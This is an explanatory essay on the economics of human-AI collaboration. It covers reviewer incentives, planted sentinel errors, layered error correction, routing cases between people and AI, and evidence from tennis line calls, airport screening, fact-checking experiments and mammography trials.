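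Antagonistic AI motivates people by recommending things they dislike. Suppose again that b = 0.6 and E = 0.5, with the manager in charge. If the AI recommends the company's favourite, the manager's effort is 0.45 and the company gets 0.68. If it instead recommends someone worth only 0.8 to the company and nothing to the manager, effort rises to 0.60 because the manager no longer benefits from the fallback, and the company's payoff rises to 0.70.

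The gain is small, and it depends on the extra effort benefiting the company, which it may not. In Athey's hiring example, as reported by Stanford HAI, an unbiased AI may provoke biased managers into reading every application so that they can argue for hiring people who look like them. Letting the AI overrule the managers removes that problem but leaves them unmotivated.

### A more capable AI can lower output

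The argument holds even without a conflict of interest over what to choose. *Human-AI Productivity Paradoxes* (Aouad, Lykouris and Zhong, 2026) studies a worker whose effort and the AI's help add up to a total input x. The AI contributes an amount a with probability q and nothing otherwise, and the worker commits to a level of effort before finding out whether the AI will contribute.

In an example built on their model, output is 2x − x² until the input x reaches 1, so each extra bit of input adds less than the one before. Effort costs 0.4 per unit, and the AI works 80% of the time.

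| AI's contribution when it works | Worker's effort | Average output |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.8 | 0.96 |
| 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.92 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.80 |

The worker cuts effort by the AI's average contribution, so the average input stays at 0.8. But the input now varies, and because of diminishing returns, output falls more on bad days than it rises on good days, which lowers the average output. The worker accepts this because they value the saved effort more than the lost output.

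Aouad and colleagues prove that output falls at first in this way if each added unit of input reduces the marginal return by a larger percentage than the last. If that percentage shrinks instead, as it does when output grows with the logarithm of input, a more capable AI always raises output. Which case applies to a given job is an empirical question. In their model, raising the AI's reliability q can also lower output, if effort then no longer seems worthwhile to the worker.

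They also mention a contracting model by Bastani and Cachon, in which an employer may prefer a less reliable AI because it is harder and more expensive to monitor whether people check a very reliable one.

### When limiting the AI is the wrong remedy

These models assume that workers choose how hard to work before they see what the AI has produced. In Aouad and colleagues' model, the fall in output disappears if the worker can instead see the AI's work and judge it perfectly before choosing. If the worker's judgement is imperfect, some of the fall can remain.

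Suppose the company in the hiring example makes the same change and calls on the manager only when the AI has no answer. The manager then makes full effort, as in the original case without AI, and the company's payoff is E + 0.9(1 − E), which rises as the AI improves. At E = 0.5 it is 0.95, compared with 0.80 when the manager decides and 0.725 when the AI does. A coordinator who can predict which cases the AI can answer gets the same result by routing them in advance. The case for limiting the AI is therefore strong only where people have to prepare or stay alert before anyone knows whether they will be needed, as drivers do.

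The case for a less reliable AI also depends on the company being unable to reward effort directly. In the model, b is fixed, and the company can influence the manager only through the choice of AI and the right to decide. Using a less reliable AI to motivate the manager sacrifices correct answers, so a company that can pay for careful work should normally try that first.

In the model, an AI with a lower E leaves more cases unanswered, and everyone can see which ones. A less accurate real AI, such as a language model or scan reader, gives more wrong answers that look right. To apply the argument faithfully, a company would withhold a good AI's answers on some cases rather than install a worse AI.

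The experiments described earlier give little reason to limit AI. In both Dell'Acqua's recruitment study and Sühr and colleagues' knapsack study, people did best with the strongest AI.

### Should the AI come last?

Who should make the final decision can also depend on how often each side introduces errors into correct work. *Optimal Integration* (Zhong, 2025) models a decision that passes through several layers, human or machine. Each layer corrects some of the errors it receives and introduces some new ones.

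If a share r of cases is wrong on arrival, and a layer corrects a share c of the errors and spoils a share n of the correct cases, the share wrong afterwards is

r(1 − c) + (1 − r)n.

Applying this formula to two layers in both orders shows that the layer with the higher ratio c/n should come last, regardless of the initial error rate r.

Suppose 20% of cases arrive with an error. A person corrects 80% of errors but introduces errors into 4% of correct cases, a ratio of 20. An AI corrects 60% of errors and introduces errors into 1% of correct cases, a ratio of 60. If the AI goes first and the person last, 5.4% of cases end up wrong, compared with 3.8% in the opposite order. The person still makes the larger improvement when going first, reducing the error rate from 20% to 7.2%. Putting the AI last works better because it introduces fewer errors, and no later step can correct the errors introduced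 by the last one.

Ordinary review gives the person the final decision, and the rule is a reason to check whether they should have it. Based on the averages from Dell'Acqua's experiment, recruiters using the AI that was 85% accurate corrected about half of its errors but replaced about a fifth of its correct recommendations with wrong ones, so the ratio of the two rates was only 2.5.

Zhong also finds that people should put less effort into early layers, where they focus on correcting errors, and more into late layers, where they focus on not adding any. Generative AI is more likely to be the last layer because it reduces the need for human effort, though its tendency to make things up makes this less likely.

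A person moved to an earlier layer may put in less effort than the organisation would like, because the AI will check their work. In the example, putting the AI last remains better as long as the person still corrects about 60% of errors, down from 80%.

Professional tennis provides a test of how much people slacken when a machine can correct them. From 2006, players could challenge line calls, which the Hawk-Eye camera system then confirmed or publicly overturned. In *Human Responses to Algorithmic Correction*, Almog, Gauriot and colleagues (2024) compared officials' initial calls in 109 matches without challenges and 589 with them. For balls landing within 100 mm of a line, the initial error rate was 1.1 percentage points lower with challenges, a difference that could be due to chance, and they found no sign that officials had become less careful.

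The kind of error did change, with officials becoming more likely to call close balls in. For balls that landed up to 20 mm out, the share wrongly called in rose by 8.6 percentage points. For balls that landed up to 20 mm in, the share wrongly called out fell by 4.1 points. A likely reason is that a mistaken "out" call stops the rally. An umpire who overturns it then has to decide whether to award the point or replay it, which can start another argument.

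The tournaments didn't adopt Hawk-Eye at random, and when Almog and colleagues looked only at events played under both systems, the shift was smaller and no longer statistically significant. Officials may also have been careful because they feared having their mistakes shown on a large screen to a full stadium, which most office workers don't face. And Hawk-Eye could overrule an official only when a player asked for a review, so it corrected just 34% of mistaken "in" calls and 22% of mistaken "out" calls near the line.

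For an organisation deciding whether to give an AI the final decision, the kind of errors that remain can matter as much as the number. Almog and colleagues calculate that if all remaining errors are equally harmful and corrections cost nothing, the officials' change in behaviour justifies spending about 32% more on the system than if they had behaved as before. If a mistaken "in" call does more than about four times as much harm as a mistaken "out" call, the change in behaviour makes the system worth less than if they had behaved as before.

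## Paying for careful review when errors are rare

Before an organisation limits its AI to keep reviewers alert, it can try paying them to check carefully. It usually can't see how hard someone checked, so it has to pay for results. Rewarding correct final outputs gives reviewers less reason to check as the AI improves, because nearly every output will be correct whether or not anyone checks it.

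Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon named this problem the human-AI contracting paradox in a 2025 paper. According to Knowledge at Wharton, they find that a company may rationally give up on careful human review even when that review would produce the best results. The company might instead limit or delay its use of advanced AI, let the AI work unchecked and accept occasional failures, or choose a less reliable AI. *The Scaling Paradox in Human-AI Collaboration* cites a related 2025 model of demand forecasting by Lu and Tomlin, in which managers may put less work into their own forecasts once they have an AI's prediction.

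### The price of a correct output

Take the earlier effort model, in which the reviewer catches errors in proportion to effort, and set k to 1, so that a full check costs the reviewer 0.5. If the employer pays R for each correct final output, the reviewer's expected payoff per case is

R[1 − ε(1 − e)] − e²/2.

The reward R replaces the reviewer's share of the loss in the effort formula, so the reviewer chooses e = Rε. To get half effort, the employer has to pay R = 0.5/ε.

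| AI error rate | Reward per correct output | Average pay for accepting everything | Average pay at half effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5 | 4.50 | 4.75 |
| 1% | 50 | 49.50 | 49.75 |
| 0.1% | 500 | 499.50 | 499.75 |

In every row, half effort earns the reviewer 0.25 more than accepting everything, which is enough to justify an effort cost of 0.125. The rest of the reviewer's pay is for outputs that the AI got right by itself. If a full check took £5 worth of the reviewer's time, the employer would have to pay £5,000 per correct output at the lowest error rate.

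Fines would cost the employer far less. When the AI errs on 1% of cases, the employer could pay 0.375 per case and charge the reviewer 50 for each uncaught error. The reviewer would still choose half effort, and average pay after fines would be 0.125, just enough to compensate for that effort. One fine would equal the pay for 133 cases, or for 1,333 cases at an error rate of 0.1%. The paradox therefore depends on employers being unable to take much money back from reviewers.

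The employer can also make checking easier. If each check takes half the effort, the employer needs to offer only half the reward. In Wharton's *Why Adding a Human Doesn’t Automatically Make AI Better*, Cachon recommends anything that speeds up inspection, which could include AI tools that help people audit other AI systems.

### Can a cleverer pay scheme avoid the problem?

In *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, Yin, Su and Li (2026) assume that pay can't be negative. They prove that if pay rises linearly with the number of correct outputs, the average pay needed to sustain a given effort grows at least in proportion to 1/ε, where ε is the AI's error rate. The same holds when only a random sample of outputs is checked, because AI errors are just as rare in the sample.

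The second result covers any pay scheme based only on which final outputs were correct, including bonuses for high average accuracy or for agreeing with other reviewers. The pay needed still grows without limit, but the proven minimum grows much more slowly. For reviewers who care only about their average pay, this minimum grows in proportion to log(1/ε).

The example shows where the logarithm comes from. Let x be the accuracy of the final outputs and w(x) the average pay at that accuracy. With half effort, x = 1 − ε/2. Each extra unit of effort raises accuracy by ε and costs 0.5, so it is worthwhile only if pay rises steeply enough with accuracy:

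w′(x) ≥ 0.5/ε = 0.25/(1 − x).

A straight-line scheme has the same slope everywhere, so it also pays for the accuracy the AI provides without help. A curved scheme can pay little for reaching 90% accuracy and much more for the last fraction of a percent. Adding up the required slopes gives average pay of at least 0.25 × log(1/ε), or 0.58, 1.15 and 1.73 per case at the three error rates in the table. Actual schemes may cost more than these minimums.

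The proof of the second result requires one pay scheme to sustain effort at every error rate. An employer who knows the error rate and can fit the scheme to it can do better. Suppose the AI errs on 1% of cases and the employer pays 82 for each batch of 100 cases with no uncaught errors, and nothing for other batches. The reviewer again makes half effort, but average pay is only about 0.50 per case. At an error rate of 0.1%, paying 824 for each batch of 1,000 cases with no uncaught errors produces the same effort at the same average pay per case.

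Batch bonuses have serious drawbacks, though. A reviewer who makes exactly the effort the employer wants still loses the bonus 39% of the time. The employer also has to find out whether every output in the batch was correct, which may cost as much as the original review. And if the AI's error rate falls from 1% to 0.1% but the employer keeps the old scheme, the reviewer's effort drops from 0.5 to about 0.07.

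### Predictable weak spots

Bastani and Cachon also find that companies benefit when the AI is predictably strong at some tasks and weak at others, because people can concentrate on the cases where it is likely to fail. Suppose one AI errs at random on 1% of cases, while another makes the same number of errors, but all within a tenth of the cases, which the reviewer can recognise. The second AI's reviewer can concentrate on that tenth, where the AI errs 10% of the time.

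With the second AI, the employer needs to pay for checking only that tenth, at 5 per correct output. The payment averages about 0.48 per case, compared with 49.75 for the first AI. The reviewer catches half the errors with either AI, but puts in a tenth as much total effort with the second.

Cachon describes knowing when to let the AI take a task as a "third skill", alongside reviewing its work and fixing it. A radiologist with this skill knows which conditions the AI reads well and which need a closer look. Predictable weak spots may become less of an advantage over time, since developers can fix them more easily than random errors.

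### Sentinel tasks

Yin and colleagues propose paying reviewers to catch errors that the employer has planted. A *sentinel task* is a case for which the employer knows the right answer and knows that the AI's output is wrong. The scheme works like this:

1. The employer turns each case into a sentinel with probability ρ.
2. The reviewer knows ρ but not which cases are sentinels, and decides how hard to check.
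3. The reviewer earns a bonus b for each sentinel they correct.

The expected bonus per case is ρbe, so each extra unit of effort earns ρb and the reviewer chooses e = ρb. The AI's error rate no longer affects the reviewer's effort. If 5% of cases are sentinels and the bonus is 10, effort is 0.5 and the expected bonus is 0.05 × 10 × 0.5 = 0.25 per case, whether the AI errs on 10% of ordinary cases or 0.1%.

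Making 1% of cases sentinels, with a bonus of 50, would give the same effort and average pay. Fewer sentinels waste less review time, but they make the reviewer's income depend more on luck. With more sentinels, the reviewer also sees errors more often, which might reduce the tendency to miss rare targets. If the AI errs on 0.1% of cases, a reviewer working at half effort finds an error about once in 2,000 cases without sentinels and once in 39 cases when 5% are sentinels.

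Sentinels make effort affordable, but the employer should pay for it only when it prevents losses larger than the bonus. If an uncaught error costs 1,000 and the AI errs on 0.1% of cases, half effort prevents an average loss of 0.50 per case for a bonus of 0.25. If an uncaught error costs 100, half effort prevents an average loss of only 0.05, and the employer would do better to let the AI act alone.

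Yin and colleagues tested their scheme on data labelling, where an organisation pays people to label some of its data and uses AI predictions for the rest. In one test, they used a Pew Research Center survey to estimate approval of the US presidential candidates' messages after the 2020 election. The sentinel scheme cost about 80% less than three methods without sentinels for the same precision. In a second test, on protein structure, it saved about 70%.

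Sentinels add nothing to such an estimate, so using too many wastes money. Yin and colleagues derive a formula for the best share of sentinels. If sentinels cost little to make, the formula gives a share of about 4.8% for a bonus of 10 and a fixed payment of 0.25 per case.

The tests used simulated workers who chose their effort according to the formula, so the savings show what the scheme could achieve if people responded as the model assumes. The scheme still did better than the alternatives when the workers made only 25 to 75% of the predicted effort. But even those workers responded to the bonus in proportion to its size, and real workers might not.

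### Planted threats at airports

Airports have long used a similar method called *threat image projection*. Software adds an X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb to the image of a passenger's bag and records whether the security officer notices it. The practice is part of UK regulation for cabin baggage, and QinetiQ's *Aviation Security Performance Improvement Using Threat Image Projection (TIP)* says the company has supported it for over 20 years.

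Airports typically add these images to 1 to 4% of bags, according to *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2025). The European Union requires extra training for officers whose scores fall below a threshold, and some airports also reward or penalise officers based on their scores. The officers in the study searched without AI advice, so the results are evidence about planted tests in general rather than about AI review.

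Sentinels fail completely if reviewers can recognise them at a glance, because then nobody has a reason to check the other cases. Partial recognition does less harm. If reviewers think an ordinary case has a 4% chance of being a sentinel instead of 5%, effort in the example falls from 0.5 to 0.4. Yin and colleagues included a fall of this size in one simulation, and their scheme still did better than the others.

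Airport officers recognise some planted images. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (2022), 51 officers rated 600 of them, and their ratings imply that about 34% of such images had a visible flaw or showed an unrealistic situation, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. The figure was 65% when the software had placed the threat among loose items in a tray and 8% when it had used a bag. Officers may start looking for signs of editing instead of for weapons.

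An employer can avoid signs of editing by reusing real mistakes that the AI made in the past. Yin and colleagues recommend this where enough are available. However, somebody had to catch these mistakes, so they may be easier to find than the ones that got through. They may also come from an older version of the AI that failed in different ways.

The airport data can show whether scores on planted items reflect skill at finding real ones. Buser and colleagues analysed 1.2 million planted images shown to 728 officers over four years, along with 1,184 covert tests in which people tried to smuggle real prohibited items in their baggage. Officers who scored one standard deviation higher on planted images had almost 50% better odds of passing a covert test. But officers found only 79% of the covert items, a smaller share than of the planted ones, so a score on planted images overstates how many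 real threats an officer would find.

The study can't show whether planted images make people search harder, because it compares officers with one another and not with officers at an airport that plants no images. Officers who only ever see planted threats may assume that a bag is safe once the system tells them it contains no planted image, which is one reason to keep doing covert tests.

The organisation must also keep planted errors from taking effect. At the airport in the study, an officer who spotted a planted item had to examine the same bag again without it. AI review needs a similar safeguard for the sentinels that reviewers miss. In the example with 5% sentinels and half effort, 2.5% of all cases leave review with a planted error, while about 0.05% leave with an uncaught AI error. If the system failed to remove one in 50 of those planted errors, the number of errors that take effect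 would roughly double.

Reviewers may reasonably object if their pay depends on a handful of tests. Buser and colleagues measured *reliability*, the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences between officers rather than chance. Reliability reached 0.7, which is acceptable for comparing groups, after about 100 planted images per officer. It took 214 on average to reach 0.8, the minimum they recommend when results have consequences for individuals. At this airport, 2.9% of bags contained a planted image, so an officer would have to screen about 7,400 bags to see that many.

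The number needed also rose over time, as most officers came to score highly and differed less from one another. They may have improved at the job or learned to recognise the images.

### Bonuses for independent answers

An employer can also pay people for solving problems themselves instead of accepting the AI's answer. Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues tested two such bonuses on 180 people recruited online (*When Thinking Pays Off*, 2026). Participants had five minutes to classify up to 30 distorted images. For each image, they saw the AI's answer and its confidence, then chose whether to accept the answer or classify the image themselves.

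One group earned 6 pence for every correct answer. A second earned 3 pence per correct answer, plus 3 more if they had chosen to solve the image themselves. The third also earned 3 pence per correct answer, plus a bonus of 6 for solving an image correctly themselves when the AI's confidence was low. The most anyone could earn was the same in all three groups.

| Pay scheme | Accepted the AI's answer | Correct | Correct where people usually beat the AI | Images completed |
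|---|---|---|---|---|
| No bonus | 50.5% | 64.3% | 49.9% | 25.4 |
| Bonus on every image | 13.0% | 63.2% | 48.2% | 26.9 |
| Bonus where the AI is unsure | 19.9% | 65.3% | 57.3% | 23.6 |

Both bonuses clearly changed how often people accepted the AI's answer, but their effect on accuracy is much less certain than Holstein and colleagues suggest. They report that the one-point gain from the targeted bonus is highly significant, with a t-statistic of 5.0. With 60 people in each group, a difference that small relative to the variation between people would normally give a t-statistic of about 0.5. Their method of weighting participants probably made the sample seem much larger than it was.

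Some people collected the bonus without doing the work. They chose to solve the image themselves, then gave the answer the AI had just shown them. The rate of matching answers was 45% with a bonus on every image and 17% with no bonus. Many matches must have been honest, since two correct answers are always the same, but some participants said they had copied the AI for the money. A sentinel bonus avoids this problem because the AI's answer to a sentinel is always wrong.

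Holstein and colleagues argue that ordinary pay leads people to rely on AI too much. In their model, people apply the deferral rule to their own effort and pay, so they sometimes accept answers from an AI that is slightly less accurate than they are. As with review, this is a problem only if the employer has more at stake than the worker does.

More effort won't help much if people combine their own judgement with the AI's badly. Wharton describes a study by Alex Moehring and collaborators in which hundreds of radiologists did about as well with an AI as without it, although the AI alone outperformed roughly three quarters of them. The radiologists gave the AI's predictions too little weight and treated them as separate evidence, even though the AI and the radiologist were often relying on the same information.

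### When employers stop paying for care

If careful work becomes too expensive to motivate, an employer may redesign the job so that it no longer requires care. Fahn, Li and Sun (2026) model this choice in *Toward a Bad Job Economy*. They assume that AI makes acceptable work much easier to produce but excellent work only slightly easier. They also assume that the firm can't observe effort or pay a negative wage.

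In an invented example based on their model, good output is worth 100 to the firm. A careful worker always produces it, while a careless one produces it 60% of the time and otherwise produces nothing of value. Without AI, the effort of careful work is as bad for the worker as losing 30 in pay, and the effort of careless work is as bad as losing 10. Another job would leave the worker 8 better off than having no job.

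If the firm pays a wage w only for good output, a careful worker gains w − 30 and a careless one gains 0.6w − 10 on average. The worker is therefore careful only if w is at least

(cost of careful work − cost of careless work) / (1 − chance that careless work succeeds),

which is 20/0.4 = 50. Now suppose AI cuts the cost of careful work to 28 and of careless work to 4. Both have become easier, but the gap between them has grown from 20 to 24, so the firm has to pay 60 to keep the worker careful.

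| | Pay | Firm's profit | Worker's gain after effort | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful work, no AI | 50 for good output | 50 | 20 | 70 |
| Careful work with AI | 60 for good output | 40 | 32 | 72 |
| Careless work with AI | 12 whatever the output | 48 | 8 | 56 |

Careful work with AI creates the most value, but the firm makes more profit by accepting careless work at a flat wage of 12. The firm and the worker both end up worse off than before the AI arrived. The firm would rather nobody used AI, but it may not be able to stop people from using chatbots in secret. It also can't leave pay at the old wage of 50, because a worker with AI would then gain 26 from careless work and only 22 from careful work, and so would choose careless work.

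The result depends on what the worker could get elsewhere. If that is worth less than 6, the firm gains from the switch to careless work and the worker loses. Between 6 and 16, both lose. Above 16, the flat wage needed to attract anyone is so high that the firm prefers to keep paying for careful work. Fahn and colleagues conclude that stronger unemployment benefits or better alternative jobs could help preserve careful work. They also show that the problem can reinforce itself, because less profitable firms advertise fewer jobs, which leaves workers with worse alternatives.

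The model's central assumption may not hold for every AI tool. A tool that makes thorough checking much easier would narrow the gap in effort costs and have the opposite effect. If firms could observe effort and pay for it directly, AI would always raise their profits.

Sentinel tests would bring a firm closer to that position. If the firm in the example could base pay on tests that a careful worker always passes and a careless one passes only 20% of the time, a wage of 36 would be enough to attract the worker and keep them careful, leaving the firm a profit of 64. But the worker would gain only 8, compared with 20 before the AI arrived, because the firm had paid extra only because it couldn't tell careful work from luck. Reviewers may therefore have a financial reason to oppose even fair sentinel tests.

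## How the best division of cases moves as AI improves

Having people review an AI's output tends to be the best option when the AI is moderately reliable, since a very unreliable AI is seldom worth using and a nearly perfect one is seldom worth checking. The width of that middle range depends on the reviewers as well as the AI.

### From a person alone to the AI alone

Take a stream of equally risky cases, with the figures from the earlier effort example: an uncaught error costs 100, k is 10, the reviewer bears half the loss, and sending a case to review costs 0.5. Suppose a person working without the AI costs 5.4 per case, counting both their time and their mistakes. The reviewer's effort is 5ε, so a reviewed case costs 125ε² in effort and 100ε(1 − 5ε) in uncaught errors. With the sending cost, the total is

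0.5 + 100ε − 375ε²

for AI error rates up to 20%. AI alone costs 100ε.

| AI error rate | Person alone | Review | AI alone | Share of errors the reviewer catches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5.40 | 6.75 | 10.00 | 50% |
| 6% | 5.40 | 5.15 | 6.00 | 30% |
| 5% | 5.40 | 4.56 | 5.00 | 25% |
| 4% | 5.40 | 3.90 | 4.00 | 20% |
| 3% | 5.40 | 3.16 | 3.00 | 15% |
| 1% | 5.40 | 1.46 | 1.00 | 5% |

The person should work alone when the AI errs on more than 6.5% of cases, review its output when the error rate is between 3.7% and 6.5%, and leave the work to the AI when the rate is below 3.7%. Within the review range, the reviewer catches only about a third of the errors when the rate is near 6.5%, and less than a fifth when it is near 3.7%. Review never saves more than 0.6 per case over the next-best choice.

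If the reviewer bears the full loss, the band widens to between 3.2% and 8.6%. It widens mostly at the upper end, where a careful reviewer has more errors to catch. Better incentives would let this organisation start using the AI much earlier and keep reviewing it slightly longer.

The three modes don't always follow this order as the AI improves. If a person alone costs 6 instead of 5.4, and the reviewer again bears half the loss, review is also cheapest when the AI errs on more than 18.9% of cases, because a reviewer who expects that many errors checks almost everything. Reducing the AI's error rate from 20% to 15% would then move work from review back to people. If a person alone costs less than 3.65, review is never cheapest, so the organisation should go straight from people to the AI.

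Real work includes both easy and hard cases, and each kind crosses these boundaries at a different time. An insurer might leave typed claims to the AI, have people review its reading of handwritten ones, and send disputed claims straight to people.

### Finding the cases where people still help

Measuring effort, detection and cost for every kind of case would be a lot of work. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (2025, revised August 2026), propose a shortcut for decisions with two possible answers, such as whether a statement is true or false. They measure a single curve, V(x), the share of cases people classify correctly when shown a calibrated AI's estimate, x, of the probability that the statement is true. The curve already reflects any change in people's effort and any mistakes in using the advice.

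An AI acting alone would answer "true" when x is above a half and "false" when it is below, so it would be right with probability max(x, 1 − x). To maximise accuracy, the coordinator lets the AI decide wherever V(x) is below this probability and sends the other cases to people. Perfectly rational people would never be less accurate than the AI, because they could always copy its answer. So letting the AI decide raises accuracy only where people use its advice badly, although it always saves their time.

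The shape of the curve also determines how much of the AI's confidence people should see. If the curve bends upwards, people do best when they see the AI's exact probability. If confident advice made people stop looking at the case themselves, the curve could bend downwards in places, and hiding some of the AI's confidence would raise accuracy.

All this assumes that people's accuracy depends only on the probability they see, not on the policy that produced it. Agarwal and colleagues tested this assumption in a two-stage experiment. In July 2024, 1,501 people in the United States each judged 30 statements based on Wikipedia, about 65% of which were true. They could search the web, and they earned 35 cents per correct answer plus a chance of winning $20. For each statement, they saw a probability from GPT-4o, which was a leading OpenAI model at the time and had no internet access.

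People were right 73.5% of the time, and the AI alone would have been right 73.3% of the time. But when the AI's probability was 50%, people were right 62% of the time, 12 points more often than the AI. When the probability was below 33% or above 69%, people would have done better to copy the AI.

The measured curve bent upwards, which favoured showing people the exact probability. In September 2024 the researchers tried five policies on new participants, who made 80,000 judgements in total.

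| Who decides | What people see | Accuracy expected from the first stage | Accuracy in the second stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI when confident, people otherwise | The AI's probability | 75.1% | 74.9% |
| AI when confident, people otherwise | Only the average for the cases they receive | 74.8% | 74.7% |
| People always | The AI's probability | 73.5% | 72.3% |
| People always | One of three levels of probability | 73.2% | 72.5% |
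| People always | Only the share of all statements that are true | 67.3% | 68.9% |

The best policy was 1.6 percentage points more accurate than the AI alone, so people did help, but almost all of the gain came from choosing whether a person or the AI decided each case. Showing people the AI's probability for the cases they received added 0.2 points, which could easily be chance. Agarwal and colleagues estimated that a program combining people's answers and the AI's probabilities in the best possible way would be 75.3% accurate. That is hardly better than the best policy, so asking people first and then letting a program decide would have added little.

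One reason to prefer the simpler policy is that it takes less human time. When people decided everything with the AI's help, they spent about 45 seconds per statement. Averaged over all statements, including those the AI decided alone, the best policy took 20 seconds and the version without advice took 16, a fifth less for practically the same accuracy.

Seeing the AI's probability made people work less. Agarwal and colleagues put the reduction at 9 to 11%, though their figures imply about 8% for time. People used outside sources on 63% of statements when they saw the AI's probability and on 69% when they didn't. Dell'Acqua found a much larger reduction, nearly 40%, between recruiters with weaker AI and those with better AI. The reduction in effort that Agarwal and colleagues found also did little harm, since they estimate that the accuracy of people's own information fell by only 0.1 points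 overall, and by 2.7 points on statements that the AI confidently called false.

The larger problem was people's overconfidence in their own information. Of the statements they rated as certainly false, 29% were true. Correcting this overconfidence would have raised accuracy by 1.7 points, compared with 0.1 points for correcting how much weight they gave the AI. Radiologists in an earlier study instead had too little faith in the AI, so the right training probably differs between professions.

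### From GPT-4o to GPT-5.6 Sol

Because V(x) describes people, the researchers could keep the same curve and replace the AI. They ran GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading OpenAI model in mid-2026, on 5,000 of the statements and recalculated the best division.

| AI | AI alone | People always decide, seeing its probability | Best division | Share sent to people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, no web | 73.3% | 74.1% | 75.7% | 45.5% |
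| GPT-5.6 Sol, no web | 80.4% | 78.3% | 81.1% | 14.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, with web search | 86.4% | 83.0% | 86.7% | 13.9% |

With GPT-4o, the best division beat the AI alone by 2.3 points. With Sol and web search, it beat the AI alone by 0.4 points, even though people still received about one statement in seven.

The share of statements sent to people can stay substantial because the rule sends them any statement on which they are expected to do better than the AI, however slightly. People's advantage is largest when the AI's probability is 50%, and disappears at 33% and 69%. GPT-4o's probabilities were often close to 50%, but Sol's rarely are. With Sol, most of the statements sent to people have probabilities near 33% or 69%, where the person and the AI would do about equally well.

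The gain is the share of statements sent to people multiplied by people's average advantage over the AI on those statements. Dividing the reported gain by the share gives an average advantage of about 5 points with GPT-4o and 3 points with Sol. An organisation would therefore need about 20 human checks to get one more correct answer with GPT-4o, and about 35 with Sol. At the first-stage average of 47 seconds per statement, those checks would take about 15 minutes with GPT-4o and 27 minutes with Sol.

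The share of statements sent to people should also shrink once their time is counted. If a person's time on one statement counted 3% as much as an error, the time spent on all of Sol's uncertain statements would roughly cancel out the benefit of fewer errors. The deferral rule would then send people only the statements where their advantage exceeds three percentage points, mostly ones near 50%.

The change is clearer if people must make every decision. With GPT-4o, this arrangement was slightly more accurate than the AI alone. With Sol, it would be 3.4 points less accurate than the AI alone, because people would overrule too many of the AI's correct answers.

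These are predictions, since nobody in the experiment saw Sol's advice. The statements that are hard for Sol may also be harder for people than those that were hard for GPT-4o, in which case even the 0.4 points would be optimistic. But the participants were members of the public, and professional fact-checkers might do much better on the same statements. Sol is probably also more accurate than measured. When the researchers examined 20 statements on which Sol disagreed with the official answer, they attributed 12 of the disagreements to a wrong or ambiguous official answer.

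### Do people still add accuracy?

Older research shows the same pattern. In 2024 Vaccaro and colleagues combined 106 experiments on people working with AI. *Collaborating with AI Agents* (Ju and Aral, 2026) summarises the result as people with AI doing better on average than people alone. But the combinations did not on average beat the better of the two working separately, according to the MIT Center for Collective Intelligence's summary of the review. Both findings would be expected if the AI is the stronger partner and people take only some of its good advice. The Sol estimates also show that people who see Sol's probabilities would do far better than people without AI, but worse than Sol alone.

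An average over past experiments isn't enough to decide what a particular organisation should do. *A Task-Driven Human-AI Collaboration* (2025) emphasises two factors that affect whether combining people and AI produces gains or losses: the type of task, and whether the person or the AI is better at it alone. The second factor changes with every new model, so many of the experiments in the 2024 review reflect a balance of ability that no longer exists.

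Newer results are mixed. Xu and colleagues found at most a tiny gain from routing varied questions to people recruited online, while Gor and colleagues found that expert quiz players and AI did better together than either did alone. In the breast-screening trial ScreenTrustCAD, one radiologist and an AI found 4% more cancers than two radiologists, and the AI alone found 2% fewer, according to *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*. Taken at face value, these figures mean the radiologist added about 6% to the number of cancers the AI found. The margins of error are almost as large as the differences, but specialists with long training seem more likely than members of the public to have knowledge the AI lacks.

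Ju and Aral randomly assigned 2,234 people to write and design advertisements with either another person or an AI agent. The teams with an AI produced 50% more advertisements per worker and better text, while the human pairs produced better images. On the social network X, the two groups' advertisements performed about equally well. The study compared the teams with an AI to pairs of people, so it doesn't show what the person added to the AI. It does support dividing a job by its parts, because people who delegated more to the AI got better text but no better images.

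### Breast screening with fewer readers

In the Swedish MASAI trial, one radiologist read each scan with an AI risk score from 1 to 9, and two read each scan with a score of 10. About 90% of scans went to a single reader, according to *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*. The comparison group had ordinary double reading.

ScienceBlog's *AI catches more breast cancers and cuts radiologist workload by nearly half* reports that radiologists' readings fell by 44%, from 109,692 to 61,248. Screening with AI also found 29% more cancers.

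A screening programme needs to miss fewer dangerous cancers as well as find more cancers overall. Gommers, Hernstrom, Josefsson and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, followed the women long enough to count interval cancers, which are those diagnosed between screening rounds.

| | With AI | Double reading without AI |
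|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of cancers that screening found | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports the result in the first row as 12% fewer interval cancers (82 compared with 93). The difference could be due to chance, since the true figure could plausibly be between 35% fewer and 18% more. The trial was designed to rule out an increase of more than 20%, and it did. The rise in the share of cancers found is better supported (p = 0.031).

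This is good evidence for reducing two readers to one on most scans, but weaker evidence for removing the last reader, because every scan still had at least one. Gommers and colleagues also gave the radiologists AI marks on suspicious areas, so the trial can't separate the effect of the routing rule from that of the marks.

The Spanish trial by Elías-Cabot and colleagues went further and let the AI clear low-risk scans alone. According to the abstract on cancer.fr, radiologists' workload fell by 63.6% and the programme found 15.2% more cancers, but it also recalled 14.8% more women. Since the AI labelled every scan it handled alone as normal, the extra recalls must have come from the scans that two radiologists read with its support. A programme that wants to reduce false alarms should therefore look first at how radiologists respond to the AI's marks.

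The best rule can also change with a software update. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* compares the version used in MASAI with a newer one on the same kind of screening. The older version gave a score of 10 to 87.1% of the cancers found at screening and the newer one to 93.5%, which halved the share scoring below 10. This strengthens the case for using fewer readers on low-scoring exams. But both versions gave a score of 10 to only about 45% of interval cancers, so the update did not help detect the cancers that radiologists had missed.

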